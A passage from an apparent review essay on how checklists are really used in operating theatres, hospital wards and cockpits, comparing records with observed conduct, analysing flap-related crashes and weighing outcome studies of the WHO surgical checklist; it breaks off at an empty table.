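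Half of the time-outs took 42 seconds or less. With about four of the eight items spoken, that leaves roughly ten seconds for each, enough for a real check, whereas the Delta crew that crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth had answered in under a second. In Copenhagen, divided attention was a more obvious problem than speed. On average, 86% of the people present had paused their other tasks when someone confirmed the patient's identity at sign-in, compared with 77% during the time-out and 66% during the sign-out.

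Møller and colleagues found a clear link between stopping work and covering more of the checklist only at sign-out, where each extra percentage point of engagement went with 0.4 percentage points more of the items covered. With 45 operations, they could easily have missed a modest link at the other stages.

Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026) found almost the same gap in a larger Belgian study, *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, which used the same recording system for 212 operations on blood vessels. Teams reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items, but the video showed that they completed 46.8%. Only the patient's name was mentioned about as often as the teams reported. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out and less thorough when they did. Observers rated the teams lower on engagement than on communication,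 attitude or keeping to the list.

In their commentary *Mining the Gap*, Turley and Brindle (2026) point out that ordinary audits are flawed because the person who reports compliance belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report that all went well. They also discuss the worry that moving the checklist from paper to a screen would harm conversation. Teams with the electronic version completed fewer items, but the observers saw no significant difference in communication or engagement. Riley, Etheridge and colleagues (2024) showed that video is practical on a much larger scale by using it for 7,243 operations at seven North American centres.

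### How staff explain an untrue tick

Nurses sometimes tick a checklist box for something that didn't happen. Aveling and colleagues spent 112 hours observing operating theatres at two British hospitals and one in a low-income African country, and interviewed 39 staff. In the African hospital, which they call Mbile, nurses always ticked the box for team introductions, although teams never introduced themselves. They also always ticked "yes" for whether someone had marked the surgical site, although the hospital had no surgical markers. One nurse recorded a specimen as correctly labelled while it was still inside the patient.

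Shifts could last 36 hours, and there were fewer pulse oximeters than operations, so a truthful form would often have recorded a failure that the nurse could not prevent. Aveling and colleagues found that the checklist made staff feel legally, professionally and personally exposed, and that this encouraged them to make misleading records. It would therefore be wrong to put the records down to laziness. The pattern is close to Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, except that here the pressure fell on individual nurses as well as on the organisation.

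The British hospitals had the equipment, and staff used the list in every operation that the researchers watched, but some treated it lightly. An anaesthetist refused to give a name because "we all know each other by now". Other staff were sure that the errors the list was meant to prevent could never happen in their theatre. Surgeons at Mbile were also sure that they would never operate on the wrong patient, although this had already happened there. At Amfield, one of the two British hospitals, surgeons had operated on the wrong site.

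Canadian researchers heard similar accounts when they interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014). They concluded that staff reviewed the list inconsistently and often documented it as complete when it wasn't.

CORESS, a British charity, publishes confidential reports of surgical errors and near misses. Corbett (2025), in *CORESS Feedback*, presents three that involve checklists. In the first, a surgeon who had expected a day in clinic arrived late to find an operating list instead, and an unfamiliar new briefing delayed the start further. Nobody marked the patient's skin lesion, but the form recorded the site as marked because someone had filled it in beforehand to "save time". The surgeon removed the wrong lesion, and the one left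 behind turned out to be cancerous.

In the second case, a patient's heart stopped on a hospital ward four days after valve surgery, and the leads for the pacemaker and defibrillator were missing from the resuscitation trolley. Staff checked the trolley every morning, and that day someone had ticked the leads as present. Colleagues later said the check was long and complicated, and seemed unnecessary because usually nothing was wrong. Either the cost-benefit account or habit could explain the tick.

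In the third case, the team did carry out the checks. To calm a four-year-old who needed an operation at the navel, a trainee surgeon drew a smiley face higher up on the abdomen as the site mark. Staff checked the child in without inspecting the mark, and the team completed a time-out before the trainee scrubbed in. The trainee then cut at the smiley face. A consultant walked in, noticed the error and did the correct operation. Asking "is the site marked?" could not reveal the error, because the site was marked. Someone needed to compare the mark with the planned operation.

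These cases show that "ticking boxes" covers several different problems: filling in a form early, overlooking an absent lead, and holding a time-out without checking that the mark is in the right place. The cases reached CORESS because something went wrong, so they can't show how often a false tick leads to harm.

### Changes that got more people involved

In *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013) had medical students watch about 100 operations at each of two neighbouring hospitals in Auckland. The first hospital had taken part in the WHO's original study, and a nurse led all three pauses. Its teams did a sign-in in 96% of operations and a time-out in 99%. The second hospital had introduced the checklist on its own, and there the anaesthetist led the sign-in, the surgeon led the time-out and a nurse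 led the sign-out. Its teams did a sign-in in 31% of operations and a time-out in 48%.

When teams used the list, observers saw two or three professions engaged more often at the second hospital than at the first. They counted a profession as engaged if at least one of its members stopped everything else to listen or contribute. The difference could be a selection effect. If only the keener half of the teams do a time-out, those time-outs will look better whoever leads them.

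Later events at the first hospital make that explanation less likely. In October 2014 the hospital divided the leadership in the same way and replaced the paper list with large posters on the theatre wall. A new observer visited in January 2015.

| At the first Auckland hospital | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Teams did a time-out | 99% | 99% |
| All three professions engaged at time-out | 15% | 92% |
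| At least two professions engaged at sign-in | 40% | 94% |
| Teams did a sign-out | 22% | 84% |
| All three professions engaged at sign-out | 9% | 25% |

Nearly every team did a time-out both before and after the change, so a completion record would not have shown the rise in engagement at time-out. The rise also can't be explained by less keen teams no longer doing time-outs.

The posters and the new leaders were introduced together, so their effects are hard to separate. Nurses reciting the paper list from memory had left out items and occasionally invented new ones. With a poster on the wall, everyone could see when an item was skipped. But a reminder doesn't fully explain the rise in sign-outs, because nurses had led almost every sign-in and time-out without a poster. The nurses said that starting the sign-out had seemed like an imposition, but that they felt supported in doing it once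 the doctors were leading their own pauses. Surgeons still tended to keep stitching while the nurse spoke, and engagement at sign-out remained low.

*Writing's on the wall* (Cushley, Knight and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in Gloucestershire that also moved the list to the wall and revised its items. Engagement by the whole theatre team rose from 58% to 100% and stayed there at a later audit. There is some reason to doubt the perfect score, because the Auckland students never saw everyone in the room engaged during the 204 operations they observed. The Gloucestershire auditors may have applied a looser standard. In *Surgical safety checklist*, New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission encourages hospitals nationwide to use the posters and insists that the list is not a "tick-box" exercise.

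The end of an operation is a bad time to ask for the team's attention, because the nurses are counting and clearing, the anaesthetist is waking the patient and the surgeon may be leaving. Tully, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist sign-out*, looked for a better time for the sign-out. They rated everyone's workload during seven operations, using a four-minute window around each of three events. Of the 28 minutes observed for each event, the whole team was free for 3 around the instrument count, 2 around the patient's transfer to a trolley, and 10 around the final closing of the wound.

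A vascular surgery department therefore moved its sign-out to just after wound closure, before anyone removed the drapes. The nurse now had to address the surgeon directly, and the surgeon had to repeat the information back. A further discussion followed in the recovery room. Active participation in the theatre sign-out rose from 21 of 34 operations (62%) to 31 of 34 (91%).

An orthopaedic department that kept the old sign-out served as a control. There, full completion of the list rose from 63% to 73% over the same months, while active participation fell from 70% to 46%. Anyone tracking only completion would have thought the sign-out was improving. The comparison was small and involved two different specialties, and some observers dropped out partway through. After allowing for chance, the observers also agreed less reliably about participation than about completion. The vascular department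 changed the timing and the script together, so better timing may not explain all of the improvement there.

Gillespie and Marshall's review fits these results. They concluded that hospitals keep using a checklist for longer when doctors lead its introduction and staff can adapt it to their work. They also criticized most studies for barely describing what the hospitals had done.

### A second nurse and a pocket card

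Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose of medicine, on the theory that the second will catch the first one's mistakes. The check works best if the second nurse calculates the dose independently. In a "primed" check, the first nurse gives the answer away, for example by saying "that's five millilitres, isn't it?"

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of them and an independent check for 1% (36 doses). The rest had an incomplete check or none. Errors were not significantly less common with a double-check than without one, although each check took more than six minutes on average.

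That finding counts against primed checks, but 36 doses are too few to judge independent checks. For other medicines, double-checking was optional, and errors were less common when nurses chose to do it. Perhaps they asked for a check when they had a real doubt, which would give the second nurse something to look for. But nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful in general.

Before starting a job, construction workers often fill in a short "Take 5" card alone, noting the hazards and how they will control them. In *Should We Cut the Cards?*, Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022) found little evidence that these cards made the work safer. Rae had earlier helped develop the distinction between safety work and the safety of work, which would lead one to expect this result. Still, the card has an obvious weakness. Workers can list only the hazards they have already noticed, and no colleague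 has to hear their answers.

### What an observer can miss

At Mbile, Aveling and colleagues saw the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they are being watched. Staff used the checklist in few operations when the observer arrived and in all of them by the last two days, but they didn't fill it in any more completely.

Researchers have tried several ways to keep observation from changing how staff behave. The Colorado observers were colleagues, and the Auckland observers were students who would have been in theatre anyway. Poon, Zuckerman and Mainthia (2013), in *Methodology and bias in assessing compliance with a surgical safety checklist*, used covert observers and found low compliance with parts of the time-out. In Copenhagen, staff had consented to the recording, but the cameras had been running for almost a year and staff had probably stopped noticing them.

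Any remaining effect of being observed should make teams look better than usual, so the true gap between records and conduct may be wider than these studies report. In improvement projects, the same effect could exaggerate the gains, because after a campaign for better time-outs, staff know what a good one looks like and can produce it for an auditor.

Attention is harder to observe, because someone who stops work and appears to listen may be thinking about something else. People can also give the right answers without stopping work. At Amfield, a nurse and a student stood apart during the checks, preparing equipment and talking. They weren't really listening but still answered correctly when called on, so a transcript of that time-out would show no problem.

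Better evidence comes from the occasions when a pause changes what the team does. In *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process*, most time-outs took less than a minute, and at least one person was actively distracted in 10.2% of time-outs. But teams stopped ten time-outs because of a safety concern, which they would have had no reason to do if they were only reciting. Biffl and colleagues noted that the literature did not show how often the checklist catches or prevents an error. A hospital could begin to find out by recording each time-out that led someone to correct a name, fetch a missing item or delay the first cut.

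## Aviation and rail: cockpit observation, flight recorders and accident reports

Airliners carry one recorder for cockpit voices and another for the aircraft's settings and movements. After a crash, investigators can compare what the pilots said with what the aircraft was doing, as the Copenhagen researchers compared nurses' ticks with video. But crashes are poor evidence of how crews normally use checklists, so researchers have also watched ordinary flights from the cockpit.

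Most routine airline checklists use a challenge-response format. Pilots first complete the set-up from memory, which Dismukes and Berman (2010) call a flow in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*. The checklist then covers only the most critical items. One pilot reads it out and then announces that it is complete.

### What crews do on ordinary flights

Degani and Wiener saw crews shorten this routine in several ways. On some night flights, a pilot took out the checklist card but left the light off and recited the items from memory. Other pilots touched the card without taking it from its slot. Some read several items at once and then heard all the replies together. Others set the switches as they read the list instead of beforehand, so there was no earlier set-up to check. Pilots often answered as soon as they heard an item, without looking, especially in busy phases such as the approach.

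Two of the six Boeing 757 crews in the study ran none of the in-flight checklists on one leg. In both cases the leg was short and the last of the day, the captain ignored the checklists, and the first officer said nothing.

Some pilots gave all the checklist replies first, then looked over the instruments to see whether the replies were true, so they seemed to know that their checks were weak. Degani and Wiener also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and nearly all agreed that the checklist often became an automatic routine, or "sing-song".

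Degani and Wiener described these habits without counting them, but Dismukes and Berman counted them two decades later. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines and tried to note every departure from procedure, however small. He recorded 899, of which 391 were in monitoring, 314 in operating the aircraft and 194 in using checklists.

| Checklist deviation | Number |
|---|---|
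| Setting the controls while reading the list, with no flow beforehand | 48 |
| Answering without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Omitting, merging or miswording an item, or not calling the list complete | 42 |
| Running the list at a bad time | 31 |
| Reciting the list from memory | 17 |
| Forgetting to call for the list | 13 |

Over half of the monitoring lapses were late or missing callouts. The callout most often late or missing was "1,000 feet to go", which a pilot should say as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, just before an automatic chime. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed it about a third of the time, often by speaking only after the chime. A pilot who waits for the chime is no longer checking the automation independently.

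Someone corrected only 18% of the deviations. The rate was 35% for errors in operating the aircraft, 14% for checklist deviations and 6% for monitoring lapses. Pilots left out a required verification 113 times, and someone corrected one of those omissions. Across all deviations, the pilot who had not made the deviation was responsible for 63% of the corrections, and so corrected about one deviation in nine.

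Captains who were monitoring corrected 28% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers corrected 12% of the captain's. An observer cannot tell whether the first officers noticed fewer deviations or noticed as many and kept quiet.

In later figures, crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations a flight, against 13.9 for other crews. This is some evidence against Degani and Wiener's worry that pilots who trust each other too much stop checking each other. Perhaps pilots who know each other coordinate better, and this outweighs any complacency.

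In a closer study of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, and about 9% put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or heading. Dismukes and Berman also stress that the crews did nearly everything correctly. They put the deviation rate well below 1% of opportunities, because one airline's checklists had 197 items and pilots could deviate on each in several ways.

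These numbers come from one observer's notes, with no second observer's notes to compare them against. Berman used the direction of pilots' heads to judge whether they were looking at the panel. This method would miss a lapse when a pilot faced the panel but looked elsewhere, and would record a false one when a pilot checked the panel with a sideways glance.

### Detroit and Dallas: a list not run and a list recited

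In August 1987, Northwest Flight 255 crashed after taking off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. These are panels that extend from the back and front of the wings to give more lift at low speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found, in *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988), that the crew had not carried out the taxi checklist and so had not checked the flaps and slats.

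A checklist can remind pilots of its items only if they remember to start it, and Degani and Wiener explain how this crew could have forgotten. Northwest pilots usually ran the taxi checklist within a minute or two of moving off. This crew was busy with new weather information and runway data, and by the time they had finished, the aircraft had passed the places that normally reminded them to start the list. The captain had also stopped calling for checklists, which left the first officer to do both pilots' parts with nobody to check the result.

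The Delta crew at Dallas-Fort Worth a year later did run the list. The first officer answered the challenge "flaps" with "fifteen, fifteen, green light", although the flaps and slats were retracted. The FAA prefers specific replies like this to "set", but every part of this one was false. The NTSB observed in *Safety Recommendation* (1989) that crews easily slip into answering by rote because the right answer is nearly always the same. At the public hearing, the first and second officers both recalled times when crew members had answered a flap challenge with the setting they expected. The NTSB saw no evidence that Delta ran its checklists very differently from other airlines.

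A truthful checklist reply can also miss an error. Degani and Wiener quote a voluntary report from a pilot whose crew had worked out that the heat and the aircraft's weight called for flaps at 5 instead of the usual 1. Both pilots acknowledged this, then set the flaps at 1 and confirmed 1 on the checklist. The reporting pilot noticed the error only halfway down the runway. The reply matched the flap lever, but nobody compared it with the planned setting.

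One short reply may also have to cover several controls. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, imagine a pilot who hears "Pressurization?", looks at one knob on a panel of eight controls and says "Set". In 2005, a Helios Airways crew left Cyprus with the pressurisation switched to manual. They had missed this during set-up and on two checklists. They mistook the cabin altitude warning for a different alarm and lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died.

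### Madrid, 20 August 2008

Several checks failed one after another on Spanair Flight 5022. Spain's air accident commission, CIAIAC, used both flight recorders to reconstruct the flight in *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011).

The aircraft first taxied out at 13:14 with its flaps at 11 degrees. At 13:25 the crew had clearance to take off, but they noticed a temperature probe overheating and returned to the stand. The flaps were still at 11 degrees when the data recording stopped at 13:42. Mechanics cut the power to the probe's heater and released the aircraft. When it began to taxi again at 14:14, the flaps were at 0 and stayed there.

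| Time | Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14:12 | After Start checklist: set the flaps, then check the lever and lights | When the crew reached the flaps, the captain asked the first officer to request permission to taxi. They skipped the item. |
| 14:16 | Taxi checklist: check the flaps during the take-off briefing | The first officer read the item. The voice recorder picked up no reply from the captain, and the crew left out the flap check. |
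| 14:22 | Take-off Imminent checklist: look at the flaps once more | The first officer read out "eight, eleven, aligned, eleven, stowed", with the flaps at 0. |
| 14:23 | Automatic take-off warning | No warning sounded. |

The aircraft left the ground at 14:24:10, and the stall warning began four seconds later. The first officer asked whether an engine had failed, and the captain asked how to turn off the warning voice. The crash killed 154 of the 172 people on board.

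The flaps had actually been at eleven degrees an hour earlier. The first officer may have mistaken the memory of that setting for the present one, an error that Dismukes and Berman call source memory confusion. The first officer may also have spoken from habit. The recording can't show which explanation is right, because the words would be the same either way.

Another spoken check by the same pilots would have protected the Spanair flight less than multiplying error rates suggests, because the two of them, hurried and interrupted, could carry one false belief from each check to the next. Degani and Wiener cite an estimate from nuclear power plants that people make an error on about one item in a hundred when a checklist has no means of marking items off. If the Spanair crew had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing to set the flaps, and the same chance of missing them at each of the three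 checks, all four failures would coincide once in 100 million flights, provided they were independent.

A warning horn wired to the flaps does not depend on what the pilots believe, but it can break without anyone noticing. CIAIAC could not establish why the Madrid warning failed. In the Delta crash, the NTSB found evidence of an intermittent fault in the warning system. Mechanics had replaced the horn three weeks before the crash, but the fault may have been elsewhere. The NTSB recommended that Boeing 727 crews test the system before every flight, which added an item to their checklist.

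### What accident reports leave out

*Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) reports that 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 resulted mainly from crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist. Because these figures cover only accidents, they don't show how often checklists fail per flight.

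Checklists leave little record when they work. On one flight that Berman observed, the captain forgot to tune a navigation radio, and the approach checklist helped the crew correct the mistake. Without an observer on board, probably nobody outside the cockpit would have known about it.

Accident files also leave out many checklist failures. At Detroit, Dallas and Madrid, the crew failed to set the flaps correctly and the warning horn did not sound. When the horn does sound, the pilots can abandon the take-off, and the only record may be a voluntary report. Accident files therefore omit most of the errors that checklists catch and most of those they miss, so researchers cannot use them to calculate the share caught. Airport security can estimate that share for baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons among the real bags, but deliberately setting the flaps wrong on a passenger flight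 would be too dangerous.

Investigators also know how the flight ended, so a quick reply of "set" to a checklist item can look like a cause when they hear it on the recording of a fatal flight, even though it would go unnoticed on a safe one. To judge how unusual the crew's conduct was, investigators need data from flights that landed safely.

### Skipped checks in the flight data

A Gulfstream IV business jet crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, in May 2014, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on, a device that holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. The required pre-take-off check, in which a pilot moves the controls through their full range, would have revealed this. The NTSB found from recorder data that the pilots had not done a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs in the aircraft, and called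 the omission "habitual and not an anomaly".

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the checks by take-off number. The pilots did two complete checks and 16 partial ones. Eight of these 18 checks were in the first 14 take-offs, and only ten were in the next 161. One crew's record can't prove why the checks declined, but the decline fits the NTSB's explanation, which AVweb quotes, that crews may come to think a routine check matters less when it never finds a problem.

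It is hard to do a flight control check without noticing that the controls are locked, because a pilot who pushes against them will feel the resistance even while thinking about something else. By contrast, a pilot can say "flaps fifteen" without checking the flaps. Pilots are more likely to skip the control check than to do it and miss the problem. A flight recorder can detect a skipped check without an observer in the cockpit, whose presence could change how the crew behaves.

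The Gulfstream also had a forcing function in Norman's physical sense, an interlock that restricted the throttle levers while the gust lock was on. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the interlock failed to prevent a take-off attempt as it should have, and the FAA had missed the flaw when it certified the aircraft.

The NTSB then asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out how common such omissions were. In *Business Aviation Compliance with Manufacturer-Required Flight Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), the NBAA analysed recorder data from 143,756 flights between 2013 and 2015 and found that, on average, 15% began with only a partial check and 2% with no valid check. The Bedford crew was therefore far outside the norm, although about one flight in six began without a complete check.

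The recorder data do not show why the omissions happened. *Flying* points out that the data are anonymous, which encourages operators to take part but prevents researchers from asking the crews what happened. Operators that share their data may also be more careful than the rest, and if so, the true rate of omission would be higher.

### Pointing and calling

One first officer whom Berman observed pointed at each switch on the overhead panel while calling it out, which drew both pilots' attention to its setting. Japanese railways have made this a formal method. *Pointing and Calling*, an introduction to the practice, explains that train crews point at whatever needs attention, name it and state its condition aloud. The worker has to direct hand, eyes and voice at the same object.

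The Japan Times (2008) describes a 1994 test by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, in which workers carried out a simple task. With no special precautions, they made 2.38 errors per 100 actions. Pointing alone or calling alone reduced the rate significantly, and doing both reduced it to 0.38, a fall of 84%. The newspaper got these figures from the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association, which teaches the method and has an interest in its success. Pointing and calling also slow people down, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. A test on a simple task is also weak evidence of how well the method works for a driver who has made the same gesture at the same signal for ten years.

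A later train-driving experiment, reported in Sato and Bowler's *Investigating an effective method of using Risk Triggered Commentary Driving*, found less benefit. Drivers passed single signals and groups of signals, with and without pointing and calling. The effect was small, and the drivers thought the method suited groups of signals better. Their preference makes sense, because a driver facing several signals has to work out which one applies before pointing at it, while pointing at a single signal requires no such choice and can more easily become automatic.

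The same reasoning suggests that pointing might have helped at Madrid when the first officer read out "eleven" before take-off, because a pointing finger would have been touching a flap lever set to 0. Pointing would not have helped with the flap item on the After Start checklist, because the crew skipped it.

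## Outcome trials: do required steps make patients safer?

Airliners crash too rarely for anyone to test a checklist by counting accidents. But surgeons perform more than 200 million operations a year, and enough patients die or develop infections for researchers to check whether those rates change when hospitals introduce a checklist.

### Eight hospitals, before and after

The study that made the WHO checklist famous had no control group. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

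Deaths fell from about 56 to about 32. The result remained significant when the researchers removed any one hospital, and it did not depend on whether a data collector was in the theatre. They kept the study under a year because surgery rarely improves so much in so short a time on its own. But the staff knew about the study, and each hospital's lead investigator had learned where the hospital was falling short before introducing the list. The measured effect therefore includes training, feedback and the attention of a visiting research team, as well as the checklist itself.

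Two of the hospitals suggest quite different explanations for the gains.

| | Site 1, before → after | Site 5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics given on time | 98.1% → 96.9% | 29.8% → 96.2% |
| All six measured safety steps done | 94.1% → 94.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Wound infections | 4.0% → 2.0% | 20.5% → 3.6% |
| Any major complication | 11.6% → 7.0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |

At Site 5, in a low- or middle-income country, the fall in wound infections is large enough to account for the whole fall in complications, and antibiotics are the obvious cause. Three of the eight hospitals had to change where staff gave antibiotics because delays on the ward were common. Infections at Site 5 could have fallen sharply without any change in how surgeons reasoned.

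Staff at Site 1, in a rich country, were already completing nearly all the steps the researchers measured, yet complications there fell by about 40%. Better communication may be the reason, since the checklist also required introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not count. The Hawthorne effect or chance could also explain the drop.

### Michigan and the English sequel

Intensive-care units in Michigan reported an even larger improvement in bloodstream infections from central lines, the catheters that doctors thread into large veins. A checklist summarised five practices: washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile barriers, preferring the vein under the collarbone, and removing lines that patients no longer need.

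Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU*, collected data from 103 units. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months, so at least half the units then reported no infections. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 by 16 to 18 months. This study also had no control group, but later work supports it. Dixon-Woods and colleagues, who studied the English version of the programme, cite a randomised trial in which hospitals outside Michigan that used the Michigan programme improved faster than the general trend.

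The checklist was only one part of that programme. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* reports that each unit's team had to include a senior manager, an infection-control practitioner, a doctor and a nurse. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape says that chief executives also had to commit in writing, and that hospitals spent five months on training and data collection before they began (*In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD*, an interview with the US health agency AHRQ, 2015).

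Sociologists working with the programme's leaders tried to explain the result in Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), *Explaining Michigan*. They proposed six mechanisms:

- Units felt pressure to conform to what other units were doing.
- Regular meetings and calls tied the units into a close network.
- Staff came to see infections as a social problem that they could solve themselves, much as members of a movement would.
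- Several interventions, working in different ways, built a commitment to doing better.
- Infection data exposed units that were not improving.
- Leaders relied mainly on persuasion, with an occasional threat of sanctions.

People who ran the programme helped devise this theory afterwards, and it doesn't measure how much each mechanism contributed. But it fits the account of decoupling. Staff can tick a handwashing box without washing their hands, but this is harder to hide when someone counts infections every month.

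England then tried to copy the result with Matching Michigan, a programme that ran from 2009 to 2011 in more than 200 intensive-care units, which joined in four staggered groups. Adult units finished with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as Michigan. But units still waiting to join had improved just as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same rate. With only a simple before-and-after comparison, the whole improvement would have seemed to be the programme's effect.

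For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours in 19 units, 17 of them in the programme. They judged that the programme had transformed one unit, boosted existing efforts in five and changed little in 11. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that someone should use the checklist while a doctor inserted the line, and only two units consistently used it that way. Hygiene was still mostly good because the government had made the same practices official policy in 2007, which shows that patients can benefit from a checklist's contents even when hardly anyone uses the checklist.

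Staff in the transformed unit were shocked to discover their own infection rate. A consultant had senior nurses watch doctors, including consultants, insert lines, and encouraged the nurses to interrupt if anything went wrong. Infections fell to zero. Under the checklist, nurses were allowed to speak up, but they could do so because consultants accepted correction in front of juniors. Elsewhere, a junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves for protection because one consultant would not allow any other way. Some units with high infection rates dismissed the data as poor.

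### Ontario's mandate

In 2010 Ontario made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations from a three-month period before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with 106,370 from a three-month period afterwards. It excluded the three months immediately before and after each hospital's start date.

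The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The hospitals had reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations since mid-2010.

In *When checklists work and when they don't*, Gawande called the Ontario study underpowered, meaning too small to detect the effect in question. Urbach and colleagues had already argued that more than 200,000 operations were plenty. The two claims concern effects of different sizes. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a halving of Ontario's death rate, a study would need roughly 8,000 operations in each period. To detect the 9% fall seen in Ontario, it would need nearly 300,000 in each, and more still because patients in the same hospital resemble one another. The study is therefore strong evidence that the WHO result was not repeated across the province,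 but only weak evidence against a small benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase.

Some defenders read too much into the same numbers. In *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* (2014), Taylor, Leitch and colleagues took a p-value of 0.07 to mean 93% confidence that 70 people had died because teams did not use the checklist. A p-value of 0.07 means that if nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. It does not give the probability that the checklist saved anyone. Another of the study's models gives a p-value of 0.13.

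They also objected that the large number of safe day surgeries could hide a benefit for sicker patients. In the study's separate results for these patients, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58% among inpatients and from 4.51% to 4.12% among emergency patients. These relative falls of about 8% and 9% are similar to the overall figure, and neither is statistically significant.

The dispute is mostly about whether the teams really used the checklist. Gawande, who helped to develop the WHO checklist, suspects that many did not, because a mandate without team training changes little, and Leape takes a similar view. Taylor, a former surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, recalled surgeons there who needed repeated reminders to take the list seriously. The suspicion is plausible because hospital records elsewhere have badly overstated what teams did. But nobody observed the Ontario theatres, so it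 remains an inference. Nearly all the hospitals also did more than issue a form, since 97 of the 101 reported some special intervention or education programme.

A simple product shows why the death rate can't settle the matter:

overall reduction = share of operations in which conduct changed × reduction in those operations

A checklist would reduce deaths by 9% overall if it cut the risk of death by 9% in every operation, or by 36% in a quarter of them. Ontario's figures are consistent with either effect, and also with a checklist that did nothing while surgery slowly improved.

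People can explain any disappointing result by saying the procedure was never properly used, so that explanation is unreliable unless someone measures use independently of the outcome. It also addresses only whether a well-run time-out helps the patient, which is what a surgeon wants to know. A health minister wants to know what happens after an order to hold time-outs, including when teams ignore it.

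Gawande also thought three months was too soon to expect results. In the US veterans' hospitals, deaths started falling only after three months and then kept falling for a year. Urbach and colleagues had tested longer and shorter periods and found similar results. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early also did no better than those that adopted it late. Neither test rules out a slow benefit that appears only where hospitals keep training their teams.

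### Other causes for the early gains

Urbach and his colleagues suspected that the early studies had exaggerated the benefit. In their reply to critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), they noted that checklists seemed to save more lives than their components could save combined. Many items, such as confirming the patient's identity, were already required in North American hospitals. Studies that happen to show large gains are also more likely to be published.

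A randomised comparison is the best answer to such doubts. *Effect of the World Health Organization checklist on patient outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports one from two Norwegian hospitals. In its stepped-wedge design, groups adopted the checklist one after another in random order, and those still waiting served as controls. Complications fell from 19.9% in 2,212 operations without the checklist to 11.5% in 2,263 with it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

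This is better evidence than a before-and-after study, because a general improvement in surgery should also appear in the groups still waiting. But Urbach and Justin Dimick pointed out flaws in a 2019 debate with Haynes and Gawande, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* The researchers knew which patients had the checklist. They also left out patients in the checklist group whose teams had not complied, which partly undoes the randomisation, because those patients may have been the sickest.

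Haynes and Gawande pointed to larger programmes with comparison groups. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, but not in the others. Staff also reported better communication in surveys, and deaths fell most where teamwork scores improved most. In Scotland, surgical deaths fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist, with no such change among patients who did not have surgery.

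The Scottish comparison makes it unlikely that a general improvement in hospital care explains the result, but other parts of the surgical programme still could. The South Carolina result is open to a different objection, because hospitals chose whether to join and whether to finish. Across the whole state, deaths did not fall detectably. Haynes and Gawande accept that the results of such studies may partly reflect hospitals' readiness to improve, and reply that willing teams still need a tool. That is reasonable, but it makes the checklist one of several things teams need. The veterans' hospitals, where deaths fell by 18%, had trained their teams as well as giving them the checklist.

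### Why careful checklists go with good results

If half-hearted use explains the Ontario result, patients whose teams complete the checklist should do better than patients whose teams don't, and they usually do. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital that introduced the checklist but fully completed it for only 39% of operations. The table groups patients treated after the introduction by how fully their checklist was completed, and compares each group's odds of death with the odds for patients treated before it.

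| Checklist | Odds ratio for death (below 1 is better) |
|---|---|
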